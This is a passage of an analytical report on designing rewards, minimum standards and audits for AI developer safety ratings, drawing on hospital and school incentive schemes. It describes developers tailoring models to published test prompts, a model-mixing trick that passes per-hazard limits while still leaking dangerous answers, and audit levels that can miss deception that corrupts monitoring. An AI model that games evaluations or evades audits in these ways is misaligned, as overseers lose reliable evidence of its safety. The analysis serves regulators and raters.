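Evidence that the scheme saves lives is weak. *Measuring the State Dependence Effect in Hospital Payment Adjustment* reviews evaluations with mixed results. In one, Figueroa and colleagues (2016) compared death rates for three conditions across 4,267 hospitals, of which 1,348 were exempt. Deaths fell by 0.13% in the participating hospitals and 0.14% in the exempt ones, and the difference was not significant. The exempt hospitals are an imperfect comparison group because they may differ systematically from the rest, as *Association between degree of exposure to the Hospital Value Based Purchasing Program* points out.

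The small size of the reward may partly explain the weak results. The domain that covers deaths has six measures, so each makes up about 4% of a hospital's total score. Assuming an average total of 40 out of 100, going from no points to full marks on one measure would raise a hospital's Medicare payments by only about 0.2%. The results therefore don't show whether larger rewards would work.

### School awards that favoured small schools

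In the late 1990s, North Carolina gave special recognition each year to the 25 schools whose pupils had made the largest gains in test scores. Over four years, 27.7% of the smallest tenth of elementary schools won at least once, compared with 1.2% of the largest tenth. Kane and Staiger (2002), in *The Promise and Pitfalls of Using Imprecise School Accountability Measures*, found no significant difference in average gains between small and large schools. The variance in gains was about four times as large among small schools, because a few unusual pupils can change the average of a small class.

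Small schools were also more likely to do very badly. All but one of the elementary schools that received a state assistance team for poor results were among the smallest 40%. A large school had little chance of getting either an award or an assistance team, so it had little reason to respond to the incentives. Kane and Staiger note that a large school could have improved its chances of an award just by splitting into smaller units.

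A developer with few reviewers or few test results is like a small school, because its score is noisier. Suppose two developers both have a true safety level of 1.9, and any developer that scores at least 2.5 wins an award. If two reviewers grade the first developer and its score has a standard error of 0.37, it wins 5% of the time. If seven reviewers grade the second and its standard error is 0.20, it wins 0.1% of the time, about 40 times less often. A weak developer competing for such an award should therefore prefer a noisier rating.

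Kane and Staiger suggest separate awards for schools of different sizes, or thresholds nearer the middle of the range. There are too few AI developers to group by size, but shrinkage would have a similar effect because it adjusts noisier scores more.

Rewarding yearly improvement also risked rewarding temporary changes in scores. The correlation between successive yearly changes would be -0.5 if the changes were pure noise, because a rise one year would tend to reverse the next, and zero if they were all lasting and unrelated to one another. For mathematics scores in North Carolina it was -0.37, so Kane and Staiger estimate that 74% of the variance in yearly changes was temporary. Safety raters could use the same method, but with nine developers they would need many editions of their ratings with unchanged criteria.

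Demanding improvement every year makes failure almost certain. Early versions of the federal No Child Left Behind Act required schools to raise their scores in mathematics and reading each year. North Carolina's results rose strongly in the 1990s, yet fewer than 2% of its schools improved in both subjects for five years in a row. Congress rewrote the rule after an analysis suggested that almost every school in the country would fail.

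To win an award, a California school had to improve both overall and in each of its large ethnic or disadvantaged groups. Kane and Staiger compare this to tossing a coin once for each group and giving the award only if every toss comes up heads. Among the smallest fifth of schools, diverse schools were about half as likely to win as homogeneous ones, although the diverse schools' scores had risen slightly more. A reward for developers that improve in all six FLI domains would have the same flaw. If a developer's safety had not changed and the errors were independent across domains, it would have a 1.6% chance of winning, compared with 50% under a rule based on its overall score.

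It is unclear whether the rewards for schools improved teaching. North Carolina's scores on a separate national test rose quickly in the 1990s, but they rose no faster after the state began paying bonuses in 1997 than before.

### The ratchet effect

If a good result this year raises next year's target, a developer has a reason to improve less than it could. Economists who studied Soviet factories called this the ratchet effect, because managers who exceeded their quotas received higher ones.

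Suppose a regulator pays $5 million in any year when a developer's safety score rises by at least 0.2 points, and a developer has safeguards ready that would raise its safety level by 0.6 points. If scores were exact, the developer would earn $5 million by introducing all the safeguards at once and $15 million by introducing them evenly over three years. Spreading them out would delay protection for its users.

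Noise weakens this incentive to delay. If each score has a standard error of 0.20, a developer that improves by 0.2 a year wins the award only half the time, and its expected total is $7.5 million. A developer that introduces every improvement at once can expect about $7.0 million, because it will probably win in the first year and still has a 24% chance in each of the next two. Making a rating more precise without changing this rule could therefore encourage developers to delay improvements.

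Under Medicare's rule, a hospital that improves raises the baseline from which CMS later measures it. This ratchet matters less once the hospital earns more from achievement than from improvement, because the achievement threshold is the national median, which a single hospital hardly affects. That median can move quickly in either direction. For bloodstream infections from central lines (tubes placed in large veins), the threshold falls from 0.760 of the predicted number in fiscal year 2026 to 0.519 in 2028, according to MHA's *Medicare Quality Programs Reference Guide* (2026). The threshold for infections after abdominal hysterectomy rises from 0.763 to 0.907 over the same period. With only nine AI developers, each has far more influence over a standard based on its peers than a hospital has over the national median.

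Regulators can reduce the ratchet effect by fixing targets several years ahead, as Ofwat does for water companies. They can also pay developers for the safety level they maintain. A lasting improvement then earns money every year, so developers gain nothing by delaying it.

### Averages over several years

Averaging scores over several editions reduces the effect of luck on any reward. The average of three independent FLI scores, each with a standard error of 0.20, has a standard error of 0.12. Larch, with a true level of 1.9, would then pass the standard of 2.0 by luck 19% of the time instead of 31%, and Hazel would fail it 4% of the time instead of 16%.

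Averaging would help much less if the same reviewers made the same errors each time. If four fifths of the error variance persisted, averaging three editions would reduce the standard error only to 0.19. Averages also respond slowly. When Maple improves by 0.5 points, its three-year average rises by only 0.17 in the first year. Under a linear reward, this delays the payment without reducing its total, because the improvement counts in three successive averages.

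For schools, Kane and Staiger found that the best weighted average of past scores explained more than twice as much of the variation in later performance as a single year's score. Simple averages achieved more than half of that gain in most cases. Medicare's hospital purchasing program already does something similar, using three years of results for death rates but one year for infections, according to Quality Reporting Center's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Hospital Value-Based Purchasing (VBP) Program Quick Reference Guide* (2024).

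Averaging scores over time is most useful when a reward has a sharp cut-off. A smooth schedule already limits how much an error in the score can change the reward, so a regulator that uses one can average over a shorter period and respond faster.

### A minimum standard

None of the five rules stops an unsafe developer from operating. Oak can collect improvement payments for years and still be dangerous, so a regulator needs a separate requirement that every developer must meet. Medicare's scheme, for example, excludes any hospital that inspectors have cited on at least three surveys for putting patients in immediate danger. An excluded hospital can't earn a bonus, however well it does otherwise, but this penalty is rather weak because the hospital also avoids the 2% deduction.

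An ordinary pass mark lets some unsafe developers through by luck. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, propose making it unprofitable for them to try. A developer pays a fee to enter the market and receives a licence whose value depends on its test results. Suppose the requirement is a true level of 2.0, the licence is worth $R$ to a developer that scores at least 2.0 and nothing to others, and the fee is half of $R$. A developer with true level $\theta$ expects to gain

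$$R\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta - 2.0}{0.20}\right) - \frac{R}{2}$$

which is positive only if $\theta$ is above 2.0. Unsafe developers stay out because they expect to lose money, and safe ones enter. This works however noisy the test is, though a noisier test makes entry a bigger gamble for a developer that is only just safe enough. It assumes that developers know their own level, care only about average profit and can't operate without the licence.

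Singh and colleagues also prove that such a scheme can work perfectly only if every random mixture of unacceptable systems is itself unacceptable. Checklists often don't meet this condition. Suppose a regulator allows a failure rate of at most 4% on each of two hazards. One model fails 6% of the time on the first hazard and never on the second, and another does the reverse. Each model breaks the rules, but a provider that sends each request to one of them at random has a failure rate of 3% on both hazards and passes. Someone who wants a dangerous answer can keep asking until the model that is weaker on that hazard replies. The regulator could forbid all such mixtures, but it would then exclude some providers that meet the requirement. Testing each model separately would avoid the problem, if the regulator can find out which models a provider uses.

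In Tsoy's model, minimum standards raise investment in safety, but strict ones reduce profits and could drive the supplier out of the market. Whether its exit would be a loss depends on how dangerous the supplier was.

### The race to the top

Anthropic argues that competition can make the whole industry safer, through what it calls a "race to the top". If one company shows that it can lead the market and still be careful, its rivals will have reasons of their own to follow, because customers will expect the same from them, skilled people will want to work for that company, and regulators will have a working example to copy.

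Economic theory gives this some support. The UChicago News article *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a working paper by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn on companies racing to build AI that can match people at most intellectual work. In their model, each company divides its resources between speed and safety. If one company can convincingly commit to going more slowly and safely, the others slow down too. But when more companies join the race, each one devotes a larger share of its resources to speed.

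A company has little reason to slow down in response to a promise that it expects a rival to abandon, so the effect of a commitment depends largely on whether other companies believe it. Anthropic and three of its rivals have already weakened or dropped their pledges to pause.

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, made a different objection in *Don't rely on a "race to the top"* (2025). He accepts that competition pushes developers to be safer, especially about faults that customers can see, but argues that it doesn't ensure that every developer adopts adequate practices. For example, Meta published its safety framework 17 months after Anthropic did. Adler proposes to "lift up the floor" by setting minimum safety practices for all developers.

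His objection seems right for any danger that one careless developer could cause alone. If eight developers prevent their models from helping to make a biological weapon, an attacker can still use the ninth developer's model. Average safety and the leader's score are therefore poor guides to how well the public is protected. Rewards for the leaders are still useful because they encourage work on new safety methods that a regulator could later require of everyone. A common minimum standard can also help the leaders by reducing what their rivals gain from neglecting safety. Bueno de Mesquita suggests that this may be one reason some AI companies call for regulation of their own industry.

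## How developers respond to being scored, and what audits add

A reward for a high safety score can lead a developer to neglect safety work that the rating doesn't cover. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), for example, can't assess what companies spend on protecting their models from theft, because companies rarely disclose it. Engineers who could improve that protection might instead work on something FLI's reviewers will grade.

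The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this problem in 1991. One of their examples was a teacher who is paid according to pupils' test scores and so spends less time encouraging curiosity, which the test doesn't measure.

### When a reward crowds out other safety work

Suppose a developer divides its effort between a measured task, training its model to refuse dangerous requests, and an unmeasured one, protecting the model from theft. Call the two amounts of effort $e_1$ and $e_2$, and let their total cost be

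$$\frac{e_1^2 + e_2^2}{2} + k e_1 e_2$$

The number $k$, between 0 and 1, describes how much the tasks compete for the same staff and computers. Each unit of either task is worth 1 to the developer even without a rating, because accidents and thefts are expensive. A reward adds $b$ for each unit of the measured task. The developer does best when the last unit of each task costs exactly what it earns:

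$$e_1 + k e_2 = 1 + b, \qquad e_2 + k e_1 = 1$$

With $k = 0.5$, the solutions are:

| Reward $b$ | Effort on refusals | Effort on preventing theft |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0 |

Protection against theft falls by one unit for every two units gained on refusals, and a reward of 1 reduces it to zero. If $k$ were zero, the reward would not change this protection.

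Let a unit of the measured task be worth $p_1$ to the public and a unit of the unmeasured task $p_2$, on top of their value to the developer. Leaving noise aside, the best reward is

$$b = p_1 - k p_2$$

If each task is worth 1, the best reward is 0.5, half of what it would be if the tasks didn't compete. If preventing theft is worth 2, the best reward is zero. The case for a reward is weaker still if a thief could remove the model's refusals, because safety then depends mostly on preventing theft, which the reward weakens.

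### Three ways to raise a score

A developer can raise its score by improving its practices, disclosing more of what it already does, or tailoring its work to the rater's rubric or test. Publishing an existing whistleblowing policy is disclosure, and it makes the rating more accurate even though it doesn't make anyone safer at first. A developer that replaces "we may" with "we will" in its safety framework without changing any procedure is tailoring, and its rating becomes less accurate.

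Testers can use secret prompts to detect whether a developer has tailored a model to the published ones. Suppose a model's failure rate on 1,000 published prompts falls from 5% to 1% between two editions, while its rate on 1,000 similar secret prompts falls from 5% to 4%. If the prompts are independent, the final three-point difference between the two sets is more than four standard errors, while the one-point fall on the secret prompts is only about one. The tester can therefore be confident that most of the gain is specific to the published prompts, but can't be sure that the model has become safer at all.

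The useful evidence about policies and procedures is mostly inside the company. Dated internal records can show whether a practice began before the company published it, after the rating, or never. A rater can also keep a few criteria secret. A company that has improved its risk management should do better on those too, while one that has only copied the rubric's wording should not.

### A simulation of secret benchmarks

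In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulate what happens when an evaluator keeps its benchmarks secret. Six AI providers compete for 51 types of customers over 40 monthly rounds. Each provider has an ability level in each of six areas, including safety, and divides its budget between research, safety and product development. The evaluator publishes scores on up to 13 benchmarks.

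The scores influence which providers customers choose and how funders allocate the money that pays for later work. Bad media coverage makes customers more likely to look for another provider, and a regulator can step in after incidents. Providers don't know exactly which abilities a benchmark rewards, but they learn by comparing their expected and actual scores. In some simulation runs, language models make the decisions for providers, funders and the regulator, and in others fixed rules do.

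Customers' satisfaction depends on what the models can actually do. The benchmarks give more weight to reasoning and coding than customers do, and less to safety late in a run, so a provider that follows the scores invests in a different mix of abilities than customers want.

The main experiment varied whether the evaluator published each benchmark's questions and weights. In the runs with language models, keeping both private shrank the gap between scores and satisfaction on 10 of the 13 benchmarks, but widened it on instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. The clinical benchmark mainly tests knowledge, but its private version gave more credit for general reasoning. Providers were stronger in general reasoning, so their scores rose even though the models were no more useful to the people who needed them.

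These results are weaker evidence about providers' behaviour than they first seem, because in the rule-based runs the different weights in the private versions accounted for 93–96% of the change in the gaps, and most of the providers' abilities hardly changed. When private benchmarks had the same weights as public ones, no benchmark's gap widened consistently. A safety rater's secret criteria should therefore measure the same thing as its published ones.

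Dave and colleagues also chose the benchmarks' weights and the customers' needs. Counting only the customers who care most about safety reverses four of the 13 results. They did not instruct the providers to work out the secret weights, which a real company might try to do. They describe the simulation as a source of hypotheses and have not tested it on a real market. The simulation could also model audits and transparency laws, but so far they have only outlined how.

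### More safety work in a faster race

Developers might also respond to pressure for more safety work by developing AI faster. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models three laboratories that each choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Arriving earlier improves a laboratory's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe caused by any one laboratory destroys the value of all three.

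A laboratory will accept a month's delay only if the delay reduces the total hazard by at least

$$N r + \kappa (N-1)\pi$$

Here $N$ is the number of laboratories, $r$ is the monthly discount rate, $\pi$ is the prize's share of the industry's value and $\kappa$ measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning. In Gan's main scenario this comes to 8.3% a month. Under a common rule binding all three laboratories, a reduction of only 0.25% would justify the delay, because the whole hazard would count and no laboratory would gain a lead.

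Gan then models a rule that makes every laboratory raise the share of its computing power spent on safety from 5% to 25%. Each laboratory responds by raising its share for capability research from 50% to 75%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 53.6%. By Gan's formulas, it would have fallen to about 46% if the research share had stayed at 50%, so the extra research cancels about a quarter of the benefit. Laboratories speed up because the added safety work has already removed some of the danger, so a month's delay now reduces the danger by less.

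In a separate exercise, safety research becomes more productive instead, but the race also speeds up, which cancels 26–34% of the benefit. A rating that credited safety work and ignored speed would therefore overstate the improvement in both cases. Speed plays the same role here as protection against theft does in the two-task example.

The model's exact numbers deserve little trust. The 75% starting probability comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose $\kappa$ so that racing laboratories would use half their computing power for research. If the starting probability is 25%, a common rule reduces it by 21 percentage points instead of 69. The model leaves out customer revenue and doesn't let laboratories choose their safety effort. It shows how an offset could arise, but no one has measured one in real companies.

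### Whether ratings have changed conduct

The clearest response to FLI's index is participation in its survey. The summer 2025 figures come from an indicator page by the Future of Life Institute (2025).

| Edition | Companies that answered | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | OpenAI, xAI, Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) | 3 of 7 |
| Winter 2025 | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, xAI, Z.ai | 5 of 8 |
| Summer 2026 | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, Z.ai | 5 of 9 |

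Cumming (2025) says in FLI's press release for the winter edition, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, that five companies took part for the first time. However, only Anthropic and Google DeepMind were new. Max Tegmark, who chairs FLI, told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions", but he has an obvious interest in saying so.

Whether companies follow the Future of Life Institute's (FLI's) recommendations is a stricter test of how they respond to being scored. In winter, FLI advised the three companies that hadn't answered its survey to do so. Meta did, but DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud did not. FLI also asked DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai to publish safety frameworks and whistleblowing policies, and none of them had published either by summer. It told Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to make their danger thresholds measurable,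 and repeated the advice to all three in the next edition. Seven months is a short time for some of these changes, but the one clear success, Meta's survey response, was a change in disclosure and among the easiest to make.

Whistleblowing policies give slightly stronger evidence that developers respond to ratings. In summer 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), only OpenAI had published its full policy, and it did so after the press reported on its restrictive non-disparagement clauses. By winter, Anthropic had shared details of its policy with the institute and promised to publish it soon, and by the following summer it had. The timing is consistent with the rating having had an effect, but other campaigners were asking for the same thing, and California's SB-53, which protects whistleblowers at large AI developers, took effect in January 2026.

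The law is an even more plausible explanation for changes to safety frameworks. SB-53 requires large developers to publish one, and FLI notes that five companies published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. All five are American or have an American parent. The four companies without frameworks are Chinese or French. FLI had graded the Chinese ones for at least two editions, so its grades alone can't explain who has a framework. SB-53 alone can't either, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their first frameworks before it existed. FLI also says that the ratings of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud largely reflect Chinese regulation.

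A publisher could separate the effect of its rating from that of a new law by comparing criteria the law covers with criteria it doesn't. Suppose scores rise by 0.5 points on the covered criteria and by 0.1 on the others. If the rating puts equal pressure on both groups, the law accounts for about 0.4 of the rise on the covered criteria, and the rating for at most 0.1. FLI has already matched many of its indicators to provisions in state laws and the European code of practice, so it could make this comparison if its reviewers graded individual indicators, which they don't currently do.

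### What audits add to the evidence

An auditor can examine evidence that companies don't publish. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance, which describe how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. They also estimate costs, but call those estimates very uncertain.

| Level | Typical access | What auditors can detect | What they can miss | Rough cost |
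|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks or months of testing one system, some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Gaps between documents and practice | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months of access to key systems, records and staff | Careless practice, selective reporting of test results | Undisclosed training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
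| 3, high | Years of access to all models and decisions | Most concealment | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous checks of hardware, software and staff | Deliberate deception, even on a small scale | Entirely new ways of evading checks | Several million dollars a year |

Only the first level was in use when the paper appeared in January 2026. Brundage and colleagues recommend the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, and consider the fourth infeasible today. Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that test AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, which could gain business if audits became normal. This is a reason to examine the case for audits closely, though the need for non-public evidence is hard to dispute.

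Audits reduce disclosure bias because a company no longer loses marks for keeping a good practice private. They can also lower a score by showing that staff don't follow a published policy. At the second level, auditors rerun some of the company's own tests and interview staff about how they make decisions in practice. They can also use tests the company has never seen, which makes tailoring harder.

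Independent audits would also make noise measurable. If two teams audit the same $n$ developers without seeing each other's work, and give developer $i$ the scores $a_i$ and $b_i$, the noise variance of one team's score is approximately

$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(a_i - b_i)^2$$

Suppose the two teams' scores for four developers differ by 0.3, -0.1, 0.4 and -0.2. The standard error of one team's score is then about 0.19. This estimate is rough because it uses only four developers, and its 95% interval runs from 0.12 to 0.56. FLI publishes nothing that would allow even a rough estimate like this.

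An audit can be accurate about what it covers and still mislead readers about the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error. Auditors might examine a company's best-known model and miss a riskier one that only its staff use. The company might change a filter after the audit, or secure its public service but leave its stored models poorly protected. The Future of Life Institute reports a similar gap in current outside testing. OpenAI disclosed that external testers finished their work only after a period of broad use inside the company.

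If each developer hires its own auditor, differences in how strict the auditors are distort the comparison, and developers have a reason to look for a lenient one. Differences in audit depth also distort it. Suppose two developers each have ten serious weaknesses, and a limited audit of one finds three while a deeper audit of the other finds seven. The developer that agreed to the deeper audit would look worse. A fair comparison needs the same scope, level and criteria for every developer, and preferably the same auditors.

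Comparing developers also requires published audit results. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, commits them to use an independent external auditor or evaluator. Gan points out that it does not require them to publish the results. Without publication, the audits may improve safety inside each company but will not help outsiders compare the companies.

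### Spending a fixed budget

With an extra $3 million for its nine-company index, FLI could hire 60 more reviewers at an assumed $50,000 each, add 150 indicators at an assumed $20,000 each, or pay for three second-level audits at $1 million each.

Assume, as before, that seven reviewers produce a standard error of 0.20. Assume also that the choice of 37 indicators adds a standard error of 0.15, the typical disclosure bias is 0.30, and an audit removes four fifths of that bias. The total error is the square root of the sum of the three squared components.

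| Use of the money | Reviewer noise | Indicator noise | Disclosure bias | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra spending | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| 60 more reviewers | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| 150 more indicators | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Three audits, audited developers | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| Three audits, other developers | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.39 |

More reviewers can't reduce the disclosure bias, because they would all read the same incomplete evidence. Even an unlimited number would leave a total error of about 0.34, hardly less than if 60 were added. New indicators have the same weakness if FLI fills them in from public documents.

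Auditing Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind makes their scores much more accurate. But the typical error across all nine developers would be 0.35, slightly worse than the 0.34 from hiring reviewers, because the other six get no audit. Audits would still be the better choice for deciding which of the three is ahead, provided that their disclosure biases differ. If all three scores were too low by the same amount, the bias would cancel in the comparison and the audits would add little.

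Auditing only the leaders would distort comparisons with everyone else. If every score were 0.30 too low because of missing disclosure, the audits would raise the leaders' scores by 0.24 but not the other six, widening the gap even though no developer's safety had changed. FLI could instead choose the three developers to audit at random and use the average correction to estimate the bias in the other six scores. Three audits would give only a rough estimate, but developers would not know in advance who would be audited.
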